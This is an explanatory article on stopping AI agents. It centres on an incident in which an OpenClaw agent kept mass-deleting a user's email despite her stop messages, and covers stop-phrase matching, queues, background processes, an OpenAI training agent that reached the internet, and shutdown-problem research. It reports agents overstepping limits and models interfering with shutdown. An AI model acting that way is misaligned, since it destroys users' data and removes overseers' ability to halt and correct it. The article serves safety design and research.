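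If Yue is right, the agent followed her approval rule only as long as the model remembered the one sentence stating it. The agent software evidently let the agent delete email at any time. A software setting that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have survived compaction. If the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, her test could not have exposed this weakness.

At 6:00 that evening, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. It was running commands to find and delete email. A comment in one command called it a "nuclear option" for everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued to issue commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

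None of the commands Yue sent from her phone stopped the agent, so she ran to her computer, a Mac mini. She later compared the run to defusing a bomb. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

The model may not have received her messages in time to act on them. Both the OECD record and Slashdot describe the agent as ignoring her, which must have been how it looked on the phone, but "ignoring" implies that the model had read the messages and disregarded them.

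### The six words

OpenClaw already had a stop control outside the model. A person could send the command "/stop" or one of six plain words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change the project made after the incident, shows the old rule. The software removed any spaces around a message, put it in lower case and checked whether the whole message was on the list. "STOP" would have passed this check, but "Stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

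None of Yue's three orders passed the check. "Do not do that" contains none of the six words, and the other two contain "stop" along with words that were not on the list. If she had sent only "stop", the software would presumably have ended the run.

This explanation for why the orders failed is an inference. In her post, Yue blames compaction for the deletions and does not mention the word list. She may also have been running a version with different code, or the software may have been too busy to handle her messages. The fix makes the inference more likely, though. The phrases it added include "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and a programmer is unlikely to have thought of the second independently. The developers also made the software accept the curly apostrophe that many phones insert in "don't".

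This first fix added 14 phrases, but one of its tests confirmed that "do not do that" would still not count as a stop. The developers may have hesitated because people also use those words to object to a single action. They soon added the phrase in version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw published on February 25. The release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) also list stop words in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic.

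| Yue's message | Original six words | First fix | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | Not recognised | Not recognised | Recognised |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Not recognised | Recognised | Recognised |

The project responded within days with a longer list of stop phrases, but phrases missing from the list still do not work. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists 20 English phrases. They do not include "stop it" or "Stop deleting my emails", although many people would probably type the second. The developers have also added "halt" and dropped "wait", so a user who learned in February that "wait" ends a run may now be sending the model an ordinary message.

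OpenClaw has kept its exact matching for stop commands, so a request to find out where the airport bus stops doesn't end the run, as it would if the agent halted on any message containing "stop". Exact matching seems right for long messages, but probably not for a message of three or four words sent while the agent is deleting things, because losing a mailbox to a missed stop is much worse than a brief, mistaken pause. The software could pause on any short message that contains "stop" or "don't", and then ask what the person meant.

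OpenClaw's browser interface had a Stop button before the incident, and pressing it triggers a cancellation, so users don't have to guess which words will work. Yue was using a messaging app on her phone, where she had only a text box.

### What happens to a message in the queue

OpenClaw queues any message it doesn't recognise as a command, such as "keep everything from the bank" sent by the mailbox's owner in the middle of a run. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four modes for handling such messages while the agent is busy.

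| Queue mode | Action in progress | Rest of the run | The message about the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | Finishes | The model can change it | Reaches the model before its next decision |
| Followup | Finishes | Continues as before | Waits for the run to end, then gets its own turn |
| Collect | Finishes | Continues as before | Waits for the run to end, then joins other waiting messages |
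| Interrupt | Breaks off | Ends | Starts a new run |

The default mode matters when someone types a stop in their own words. OpenClaw now defaults to steer. openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, carries an older version of the documentation in which the default is collect. If Yue's agent was in collect mode, her question and her three orders would not have reached the model until the deletions were over.

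Her settings are unknown, so this too is an inference. It would explain why the agent didn't even answer the question she asked at 6:00. It would also make the incident a failure to deliver her messages, rather than a case of a model reading an order to stop and carrying on.

Steer gets a message to the model sooner but doesn't interrupt an action already running. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains the timing. Say the model has requested five deletions to run one after another, and the second is running when the message about the bank arrives. The second deletion finishes and the software skips the other three. It then sends the model a notice that they did not run, followed by the message. If the model has requested that all five run at once, they start together and the software skips none of them.

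A single action can also be very large. The comment in Yue's chat about looping until everything old was gone suggests a command that repeats itself. The agent software would treat such a loop as one action, however many emails it deleted, so in steer mode an order to stop would reach the model only after the loop had finished. OpenClaw sets no time limit on this wait by default.

OpenClaw's browser interface partly solves this problem with a "Send now" link, which may appear under a waiting message, but only if the software can safely interrupt the running action. Clicking the link interrupts that action, gives the message to the model and lets the run continue. An owner could use it to tell the agent to keep sorting email but leave the bank's messages alone.

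Interrupt mode would probably have helped Yue most, because any message ends the current run. "Do not do that" would have worked as well as "stop". But "thanks, looking good" would also end the run, so few people would want this mode all the time. OpenClaw then starts a new run with the latest message, so the model still decides what to do next and might resume the deletions if it misunderstood.

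The typing indicator on the owner's phone can make the delay worse. OpenClaw shows it as soon as a message enters the queue, even if the message then waits there. An owner could reasonably think that the agent has read the order and is dealing with it. In an emergency, the owner may therefore wait a minute, which is long compared with the time budget for the mailbox.

OpenClaw warns that asking the agent in ordinary language to stop does not confirm that it has stopped. The recognised stop commands go through a separate cancellation process, which reports what happened. If the software reports how many tasks it ended, that is some evidence that the agent stopped, whereas the model's own statement that it has stopped is just more text.

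When someone stops a whole conversation with the agent, the software cancels that person's queued messages before it ends the active run. Otherwise, ending the run could release the next queued message, and the agent would start working again just after the person had stopped it.

### Commands that keep running in the background

Even a correctly recognised stop may leave some of the work running, because an agent often starts other programs that then run without the model. In the invoice job, the model might write a short script that emails the invoices to all 500 customers and have the agent software start it. The model may then have nothing to do until the script ends.

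OpenClaw normally moves a command into the background if it takes longer than ten seconds, so that the agent can do other work. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, the Stop button and "/stop" cancel these commands too. The software waits for them to shut down and reports any whose shutdown it could not confirm.

The exception is a program that the agent starts as an independent service, which keeps running after a stop. This makes sense for something like a test version of a website, which its owner wouldn't want to lose by cancelling a later request. To end a service, someone has to send a separate kill command that identifies it, or reset or delete the whole conversation.

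The model sets the details of each command, including whether to run it as a service. OpenClaw's instructions reserve this option for programs that are meant to be independent, but a model could use it for the invoice script by mistake. The clerk's "/stop" would then end the run, but the script would keep sending invoices. So even when the agent software enforces a stop, its effect can depend on a choice the model made earlier.

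The separate kill command may also depend on the model, because OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to run it for them. That is convenient when the agent is working normally, but when it isn't, the clerk would be relying on the model to stop the one program that the stop outside the model had missed.

A kill command can also succeed before the program has ended. OpenClaw first reports that it has requested the cancellation and marks the ending as unconfirmed. Someone has to check again to learn whether the program has ended. A single "Stopped" message would not distinguish the request from the ending. A latched emergency stop button likewise doesn't confirm that the machine has stopped.

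Shutting down OpenClaw itself is more drastic but may not stop everything. A command that the owner has marked as durable can survive a restart. On a Mac, a command can keep running after someone force-quits OpenClaw, until the command next tries to produce output. Some programs detach themselves from the command that started them, and on a Mac OpenClaw can't detect those programs. They keep running after it closes, and the owner has to end them through the operating system.

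Someone who runs to the computer to stop an agent, as Yue did, therefore needs to know what to shut down. Closing the chat window may have no effect on the agent, and closing the agent software may not be enough to stop it. Switching off the computer stops everything running on it, but not work the agent has handed to another server, such as emails waiting to be sent.

### Stop commands in other agents

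The makers of other agents distinguish messages from commands in different ways. According to Anthropic, Claude Code usually holds a command typed during a response until the current turn ends. A few commands run immediately, including those that show the agent's status and task list, so a user can check what the agent is doing without waiting. That would have been useful to Yue at 6:00. Stopping Claude Code is a separate action.

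Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes a separate tool that Docker's agent program uses to stop background jobs, which requires the job's identification number. If the agent is waiting for a job to finish, the wait ends after 60 seconds by default, but the job continues. A person who sees that the agent has stopped waiting could easily conclude that the job is over.

Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has separate commands to pause, resume and stop a repeating task. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, the owner can also limit the number of repetitions in advance or have a second model end the loop once a condition holds. The limit is more dependable because it requires only counting, while the second model has to judge correctly whether the condition holds.

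The word "stop" ends the current run in OpenClaw, one numbered job in Docker's program and a repeating task in Hermes Agent. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but someone who changes agents has to learn the commands again, perhaps during the first emergency. Factory workers who change jobs, by contrast, can expect the emergency stop to be a red button on a yellow background.

These differences also limit what a survey of stop controls can show. The 2025 AI Agent Index found a documented pause or stop for 20 agents, but some of these controls may end the conversation and leave a background script running. A more demanding survey would test this by starting a long job on each agent, stopping it and checking whether anything was still running a minute later.

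### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reasoning

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate "outside the agent's reasoning loop" and have system privileges, so that whether they work does not depend on the model.

Several organisations have adopted versions of this rule. A case study on OpenClaw by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends running emergency switches on a separate layer of the system that the agent can't tamper with. Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the Back key or the function that ends a program. This protects controls that people already know how to use, so they don't have to remember a new command.

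Shutting an agent down need not be the only response. Bengio and colleagues want people to be able to redirect an agent without ending the job, and interventions to become stronger gradually. IBM's framework for agents, AGENTSAFE, first limits how often the agent can act, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and only in critical cases uses a switch that ends the run permanently. For the mailbox agent, the software might slow the deletions at the first sign of trouble, block access to the mailbox at the second and shut the agent down at the third. An owner who is unsure whether anything is wrong will probably find it easier to slow an agent than to shut it down.

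All of this is expert advice and company policy, and the report does not measure how much harm such designs prevent. The reasoning behind the principle is still strong. A stop is most useful when the agent has misunderstood its task or lost an instruction, which is also when a stop that relies on the agent's understanding is least dependable.

OpenClaw's February design shows that putting the stop control outside the model isn't sufficient. The agent software, rather than the model, checked for six words, and it would have ended the run if Yue had typed one of them. If the inference is right, the control failed her because the message she sent from her phone had to match one of those words exactly. The whole route from the person to the running program has to be outside the model, and the person has to be able to use it without remembering specific words.

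The recommended separate layer would address another weakness in OpenClaw's design. OpenClaw can run commands on the same computer as the software that is supposed to stop it, so a command meant to free up memory might close that software by accident. A switch on a different machine, or in the operating system with permissions that the agent lacks, would keep working. Most owners of a personal assistant on a home computer may not bother with a second machine, but restricting permissions takes little effort.

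### An automatic stop that failed

Stops outside the model can fail too, even at a company with monitoring and staff to respond. On September 20, 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training reached the public internet from a closed environment. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

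The episode lasted roughly two hours and 40 minutes, and someone acknowledged the problem after the first 15 minutes. Instant detection would have shortened it by only about a tenth. Most of the delay came after someone had noticed the problem, in steps that are usually supposed to be quick.

The times don't show what staff did in between. They may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, which calls for an alert that also shows whether the run is still going. Or they may have known that it hadn't and struggled to end the run by hand. In that case staff need a manual stop they have practised, because two and a half hours is too long for a backup to take.

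## When the system has a reason to avoid being stopped

Delivery faults are enough to explain why Summer Yue's messages didn't stop her agent. But a system that pursues a goal can also have a reason to avoid being stopped, and then a stop command may fail even if it arrives.

### Why a goal is enough

Suppose the clerk's invoice agent earns one point for each invoice it sends and always picks the course of action with the highest expected score. It has sent 200 of the 500 invoices, so stopping it now would leave it with 200 points instead of 500. Any easy action that makes the Stop button less likely to work therefore raises its expected score. This is true even if the agent feels no fear and has no desire to live, and even though the button isn't part of its goal.

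A system with a task to finish can have a reason to avoid being stopped because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses the line against the view that an AI would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. When researchers in this field say that an agent prefers something, they usually mean only that it reliably chooses it.

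The argument has gaps. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want, so staying switched on could help with the invoices and still be the worse choice overall. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a mathematical version of the argument on the grounds that we can't predict much about how a particular agent will behave from what most possible goals would favour.

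Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI could destroy humanity because nobody would be able to shut it down. A failed stop is a problem for a clerk even when humanity is not at risk, and Thorstad doesn't dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Thorstad summarises tests from 2025 and 2026 in which some leading models sometimes interfered with being shut down. Clearer instructions usually reduced the interference, and in one follow-up eliminated it. This pattern suggests conflicting instructions more than a wish to survive, though that doesn't help a person whose stop fails.

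A reason to avoid a stop matters only if the agent can act on it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, note that it is easy to make a simple program shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when a system can disable the shutdown code, talk people out of pressing the button, or build other programs that have no button. An invoice agent that can only send invoices can't do any of these things, but one that can run any command on the computer hosting its stop control might be able to.

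### The robot that learned to stay indoors

An agent can also learn to avoid stops by trial and error. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip.

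If we ignore the time it takes to go out, an outdoor trip is now worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers gave the outdoor job the higher reward because it mattered more. Nobody made a mistake, and each stop protected the robot from the rain. In another setting, the same kind of learning could teach a robot to disable the button.

Orseau and Armstrong propose keeping interruptions out of what the robot learns about its task. When someone presses the button, the software temporarily replaces the robot's choices with fixed instructions, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff." The learning program treats these actions as if the robot had chosen them itself.

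In their definition, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't change how it eventually behaves when left alone. In the long run, its own choices must approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The warehouse robot, if safely interruptible, would keep going out for boxes however often people had shut it down in the rain.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of how much reward each action is likely to lead to in each situation. After every step, they move the entry for the last action towards a new estimate:

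Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where its table lists a value of 1 for carrying a box and 0 for shutting down. It starts to rain, and someone presses the button. Q-learning credits going outside with the 1, because carrying a box was the best action available, even though the robot didn't get to do it. Sarsa credits it with the 0 for shutting down. If half the trips are rainy and we leave out *γ* and any later rewards, Sarsa's value for going outside settles at about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting.

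Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible, and Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the modified Sarsa updates its table with an action the robot would have picked by its own rule, instead of the one the button forced.

The result for Q-learning holds only if the stop works through the robot's own actions. If a person instead picks up the robot and carries it indoors, Q-learning would presumably learn that trips in the rain earn nothing, because that is now true of the robot's environment.

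Orseau and Armstrong's proof also requires the software to ignore some presses of the stop control, though less and less often as the robot learns. If every press took effect, the robot might never learn the value of some situations. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press could fail up to one time in ten on the robot's hundredth visit to a situation, and up to one time in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. ISO's standard wouldn't allow this in an emergency stop. Designers could avoid the conflict by training the robot in a simulation, where an ignored press hurts nobody.

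Orseau and Armstrong also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to do well in a very wide range of worlds, though no real computer could run it. So an agent can be very good at learning without resisting interruption. But they left open whether policy search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a table of values, can easily be made safe in this way. Developers usually train language models with such methods, so the result for Q-learning doesn't carry over to the clerk's agent.

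Newspapers called the work Google's "big red button". *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the work to several agents learning together, calls that description misleading because the technical challenge is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid a kill switch, not installing one. OpenClaw's trouble with stop phrases suggests that installing a stop control can go wrong too.

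### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being stopped, although a stop often means that something is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use that information. In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It has three options: act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off.

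Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human knows exactly what the action is worth, the human allows it when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision improves the result by the robot's own standard. It therefore doesn't need a rule against tampering.

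Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting without permission.

The 0.4 is also the probability the robot assigns to being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting is better than acting only if the human's error rate is below that probability. So the more confident the robot is, the more accurate the human must be for waiting to be the better choice.

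| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is 99 percent sure its action is right does better by bypassing a human who errs one time in twenty. If its confidence is justified, people benefit. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But an invoice agent that is wrongly 99 percent sure that the old account number is correct would overrule the clerk, who knows better. An overconfident agent is more likely to need stopping and has more reason to avoid it.

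Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's reason to wait but makes it less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. An agent that was unsure about everything would ask the clerk about all 500 invoices, and the clerk would probably stop reading the requests.

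### What the game leaves out

The robot in the game waits for an answer before it acts, so the game is a better model of an approval request than of a Stop button. If the clerk doesn't press Stop during a run, it may be only because nobody is watching, so an agent would be wrong to treat that as consent.

The human in the basic game also knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. That uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the robot will wait, as the table also shows.

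*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how private information can also change the robot's incentives. If the invoice agent has read a letter from the bank that the clerk hasn't seen, it may expect the clerk to stop it for a bad reason. The agent can fix this by showing the clerk the letter, but if it can't do so in time, it may have a reason to carry on.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about the action another way might disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself.

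Soares and colleagues had raised a more basic objection the year before. Suppose designers tell a system to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies people. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist being switched off to stop it drugging people. The system is uncertain about which drugs to use, but it is certain of the goal, which the designers got wrong.

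A defender of the game can reply that its robot treats the press as evidence of what people want. This works if the designers have correctly specified how the robot should interpret a press. The approach gives the designers less to get right, but an error in that specification could still leave people unable to correct the system.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its makers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. To study the problem in miniature, they set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button:

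1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any other programs it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

None of the designs they examined met all five requirements. Eleven years later, Nayebi (2026) restated the requirements as a definition of corrigibility.

Rewarding the system for shutting down after a press is the obvious design, but it can give the system a reason to prevent or cause the press. Suppose the invoice agent expects 500 points for finishing the job. It gains by preventing the press if a shutdown earns it 100 points, and by causing one if a shutdown earns it 900, perhaps by sending invoices so wrong that the clerk presses the button. Only a reward of exactly 500 removes both incentives, and that figure changes as soon as the agent learns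 that half the addresses are out of date and expects a different score for the job.

A technique called utility indifference automatically adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that this meets the first requirement but causes problems with the others.

One problem is that the agent won't do even a little extra work to make the programs it builds obey the shutdown button, because the adjustment compensates it for anything it would lose in a shutdown. If it writes software to run heavy machinery, the agent might stop when told to while the machinery keeps going. A background script that survives OpenClaw's stop command has a similar effect without any such incentive.

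The other problem is that the adjustment can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose the agent will earn 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10. The adjustment makes a press worth as much as no press, so the agent counts 10 for tails as well. Its expected score doubles, though the coin is no more likely to land heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive after bad luck to make a person press it.

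Soares and colleagues also find penalties for tampering inadequate, because an agent with a reason to tamper would look for a method that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They want designers to remove the incentive to tamper, and think it unwise to build a system that has an incentive to resist but can't.

That advice is sound for a system that can find gaps its makers missed. For an invoice agent, restricted permissions and a stop outside the model are available now, but there may not yet be a reliable way to remove its incentive to avoid being stopped. Developers can use these controls and still work on the incentive.

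*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

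Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty to the agent's ability to rank every outcome against every other. Unless such an agent considers a short run and a long run exactly equally good, it will either resist or seek shutdown. That balance is almost impossible to keep, because any small improvement to one run makes the agent prefer it.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The invoice agent would prefer a ten-minute run with more correct invoices to one with fewer, and the same would be true of two hour-long runs. But no number of extra invoices would make it prefer an hour-long run to a ten-minute one. Given a choice between the two lengths, it would pick at random.

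People have preferences of this kind about ice cream, though they may sound incoherent. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and plain mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. A single score for each flavour can't represent this, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which need different scores.

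Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, so it won't give up anything to delay shutdown. This holds even if its other goals are bad. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would still let people switch it off. Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, for when developers have failed both to make an agent do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

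Developers train agents this way by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Thornley reports that the method has worked on simple learning programs, which are very different from an agent with access to a company's accounts.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, describes a possible loophole in which an agent causes the shutdown button to be pressed in some cases and prevents it in others, so that the overall chance of a press stays the same but the uninterrupted runs go better. People would then lose control over when the agent stops. In a reply, Thornley argues that interfering with the button takes time and effort, which leaves the agent worse off at some run length and better off at none, so it would already reject the plan. The reply is convincing where interference does take time and effort, but it gives less assurance about an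 agent that could block the button without either.

Thorstad objects that indifference to run length makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two moves, or for five if it first steps on a particular square. An ordinary agent takes the extra moves and collects more coins, but an agent of Thornley's kind takes them only half the time, however many coins they would bring.

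Thorstad would rely more on the information an agent gets from a request to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but it drops it when told to. An agent that cares at all about people's wishes should likewise take an urgent request to stop as a sign that carrying on could be very bad.

A good agent would respond that way, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that have turned out badly. How much an agent loses by being indifferent to the length of a run also depends on its job. An invoice agent loses little, because the clerk can decide whether the run should continue. An agent that has to keep an online service running overnight, unattended, could lose a lot. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the approaches in an agent that is unsure what people want and whose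 preferences about its task don't depend on its preferences about shutdown.

### Whether a red button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The “big red button” is too late*, object to the emphasis on stopping. An emergency button deals with a system that has already gone wrong, and the person beside it may not press it in time. They would rather test the system continually while it is in use, to find errors before any harm is done.

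Their design includes an "ethical core" that generates scenarios and runs the system's decisions in a simulated world. The core has to stay hidden from the system, which could otherwise learn to behave well only during tests. This may be difficult with a language model, which might detect small differences between a simulated office and a real one.

A button alone is a poor defence, which is why ISO puts guards ahead of emergency stops. But testers can try only the situations that they or their software generate, while a stop control also works on problems that nobody predicted. Continual testing needs a stop control too. If the hidden core detects that the invoice agent has begun to misbehave, something still has to halt the agent, which is sending real invoices. It makes sense to use both early evaluation and a stop control, because evaluation makes emergencies rarer and a stop limits the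 damage from those that still happen.

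## What happens to work already under way

An agent that obeys a stop immediately can still leave a job half done. Pan's *Cancel-Safe Agents*, a software engineer's blog post, opens with an imagined case in which a user presses Stop and the screen shows "stopped". The agent has already sent two emails and put a meeting in the user's calendar, and a chat message is being sent. The label is accurate in that the model has stopped writing, but the user probably cares more about the emails.

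Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip to see a client. The agent buys a $420 flight for Tuesday, emails the client the arrival time and sends a request for a seat on an airport shuttle. It hasn't booked the hotel yet when the traveller remembers that the meeting is on Thursday and presses Stop.

### What the screen should report

| Action | State at the stop | What the screen should report |
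|---|---|---|
| Flight | Finished | Booked for Tuesday, $420 paid. Stopping did not cancel it. Refund if you cancel today: $300 |
| Email to the client | Finished | Sent at 10:42. No way to recall it |
| Airport shuttle | In progress | Request sent, no answer yet. Checking with the company |
| Hotel | Not started | Not booked, nothing charged |

A traveller who sees only "Stopped" might assume that the flight booking was cancelled too and buy another ticket. The list should also include any helper program the agent started that is still running.

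The status of the shuttle booking is the hardest to report correctly. The company may never have received the request, may still be working on it, or may have booked the seat and not yet replied. Cancelling the request doesn't show which of these happened. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI programs to outside tools, warns that a cancellation can arrive after the work is done. It recommends that apps show when someone has requested a cancellation. Until the shuttle company replies, "Cancellation requested" is more accurate than "Cancelled".

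The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, which covers long jobs, requires a tool to acknowledge a request to cancel but not to stop the work, so the job may still finish. The agent software may delete its record of the job as soon as it sends the request, without checking how the job ended. For ordinary requests, the main standard recommends ignoring any answer that arrives after a cancellation.

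These rules keep the software simple, and they do no harm if the cancelled job was a web search. With the shuttle booking, the agent software could discard the confirmation of a seat that the traveller has to pay for. Software that buys things should keep checking until it has confirmed whether the purchase went through.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in all six, an action could still take effect after a cancellation.

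An on-screen confirmation that work has stopped is reliable only if the app checks before sending it. When a user presses the stop button that Slack shows for an agent, Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* notifies the app that runs the agent. The app is then supposed to stop the work, clean up and confirm to the user that it has stopped, but a careless developer could make it send the confirmation first.

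Stopping a little later can make the result easier to report. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, which documents a toolkit for building agents, describes three ways to cancel: immediately, after the model finishes its reply, or after the current tool actions finish. The choice is similar to cutting a machine's power at once or braking it first. If the software waits for the shuttle request to finish, the traveller learns that a seat is booked for the wrong day and can cancel it. If the software interrupts the request, perhaps nobody will know whether a seat was booked.

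Waiting to stop makes sense for a short action like a booking, but not for a command that is emptying a mailbox, which deletes more messages the longer it runs. CloudWeGo's toolkit can also wait for a safe point, then cancel immediately if the wait is too long.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a task's state that a program can return to. If the trip agent saves one after each step, the traveller can resume the run later, and the saved state will show that the agent has already bought a flight. Without a checkpoint, the agent might start again and buy a second flight.

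The software can still stop between paying the airline and saving the record, in which case the checkpoint shows no flight. A common precaution is to record the intended action beforehand and its result afterwards. If the record contains "about to pay for the flight" but no result, the payment was in progress when the software stopped, and the software has to check with the airline before doing anything else.

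Anthropic's Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user message and keeps copies of the edited files for the latest 100 checkpoints. Typing "/rewind", or pressing Esc twice when the text box is empty, opens a menu of earlier messages from which the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves the edits in the files but removes the record of them from the conversation, so the model may treat the edits as unexpected or repeat them.

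Rewinding undoes edits that Claude Code made with its own editing tools, but it doesn't restore files that the agent changed or deleted by running a command. It usually doesn't undo edits by helper agents either. If the agent has emptied a folder with a command, the programmer may therefore open the menu and find no option to restore files. Anthropic advises people to keep using version control, which stores a permanent history of a project.

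### Actions that can safely be repeated

If the shuttle company's system can't confirm whether it received the request, the agent software could send it again, but the traveller might end up with two seats. Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the seat to 14C" is idempotent, while "add one suitcase" isn't.

Developers can make a booking idempotent by attaching a unique reference number to it. If the same number arrives twice, the company returns the first booking instead of making a second. This would also solve the clerk's problem with the 201st invoice, which the agent may have sent without recording it. But it works only if the receiving system recognises the numbers, and the agent's developer often can't control that.

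### Delaying actions

A system can also delay an action so that there is still time to cancel it. Pan's *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (2026) describes agent software that holds emails, card charges and deletions in a buffer until the model has finished its reply normally and, if the developer wants, the user has approved. Gmail's "undo send" also holds emails back, but for a fixed time. If the trip agent had held its email until the end of the run, the stop could have discarded it.

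Some actions can't wait that long. The flight may sell out, and the agent can't choose a shuttle until it knows when the plane lands. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, suggests reserving everything a job needs for a limited time before carrying out the work. The trip agent could hold a seat and a hotel room for an hour, and pay only when it had both. If the traveller stopped the agent before it paid, the holds would expire.

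Microsoft also advises developers to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks. For the trip, one such check is whether the flight is on the same day as the meeting. An agent with access to the traveller's calendar could have checked this before spending $420.

### Compensating actions

The idea of making up for steps that a system can't erase comes from database research. In the 1980s, long jobs locked parts of a database and kept shorter jobs waiting. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions so that other jobs could run in between. If the series broke off partway, the database would run compensating transactions to offset the steps already completed.

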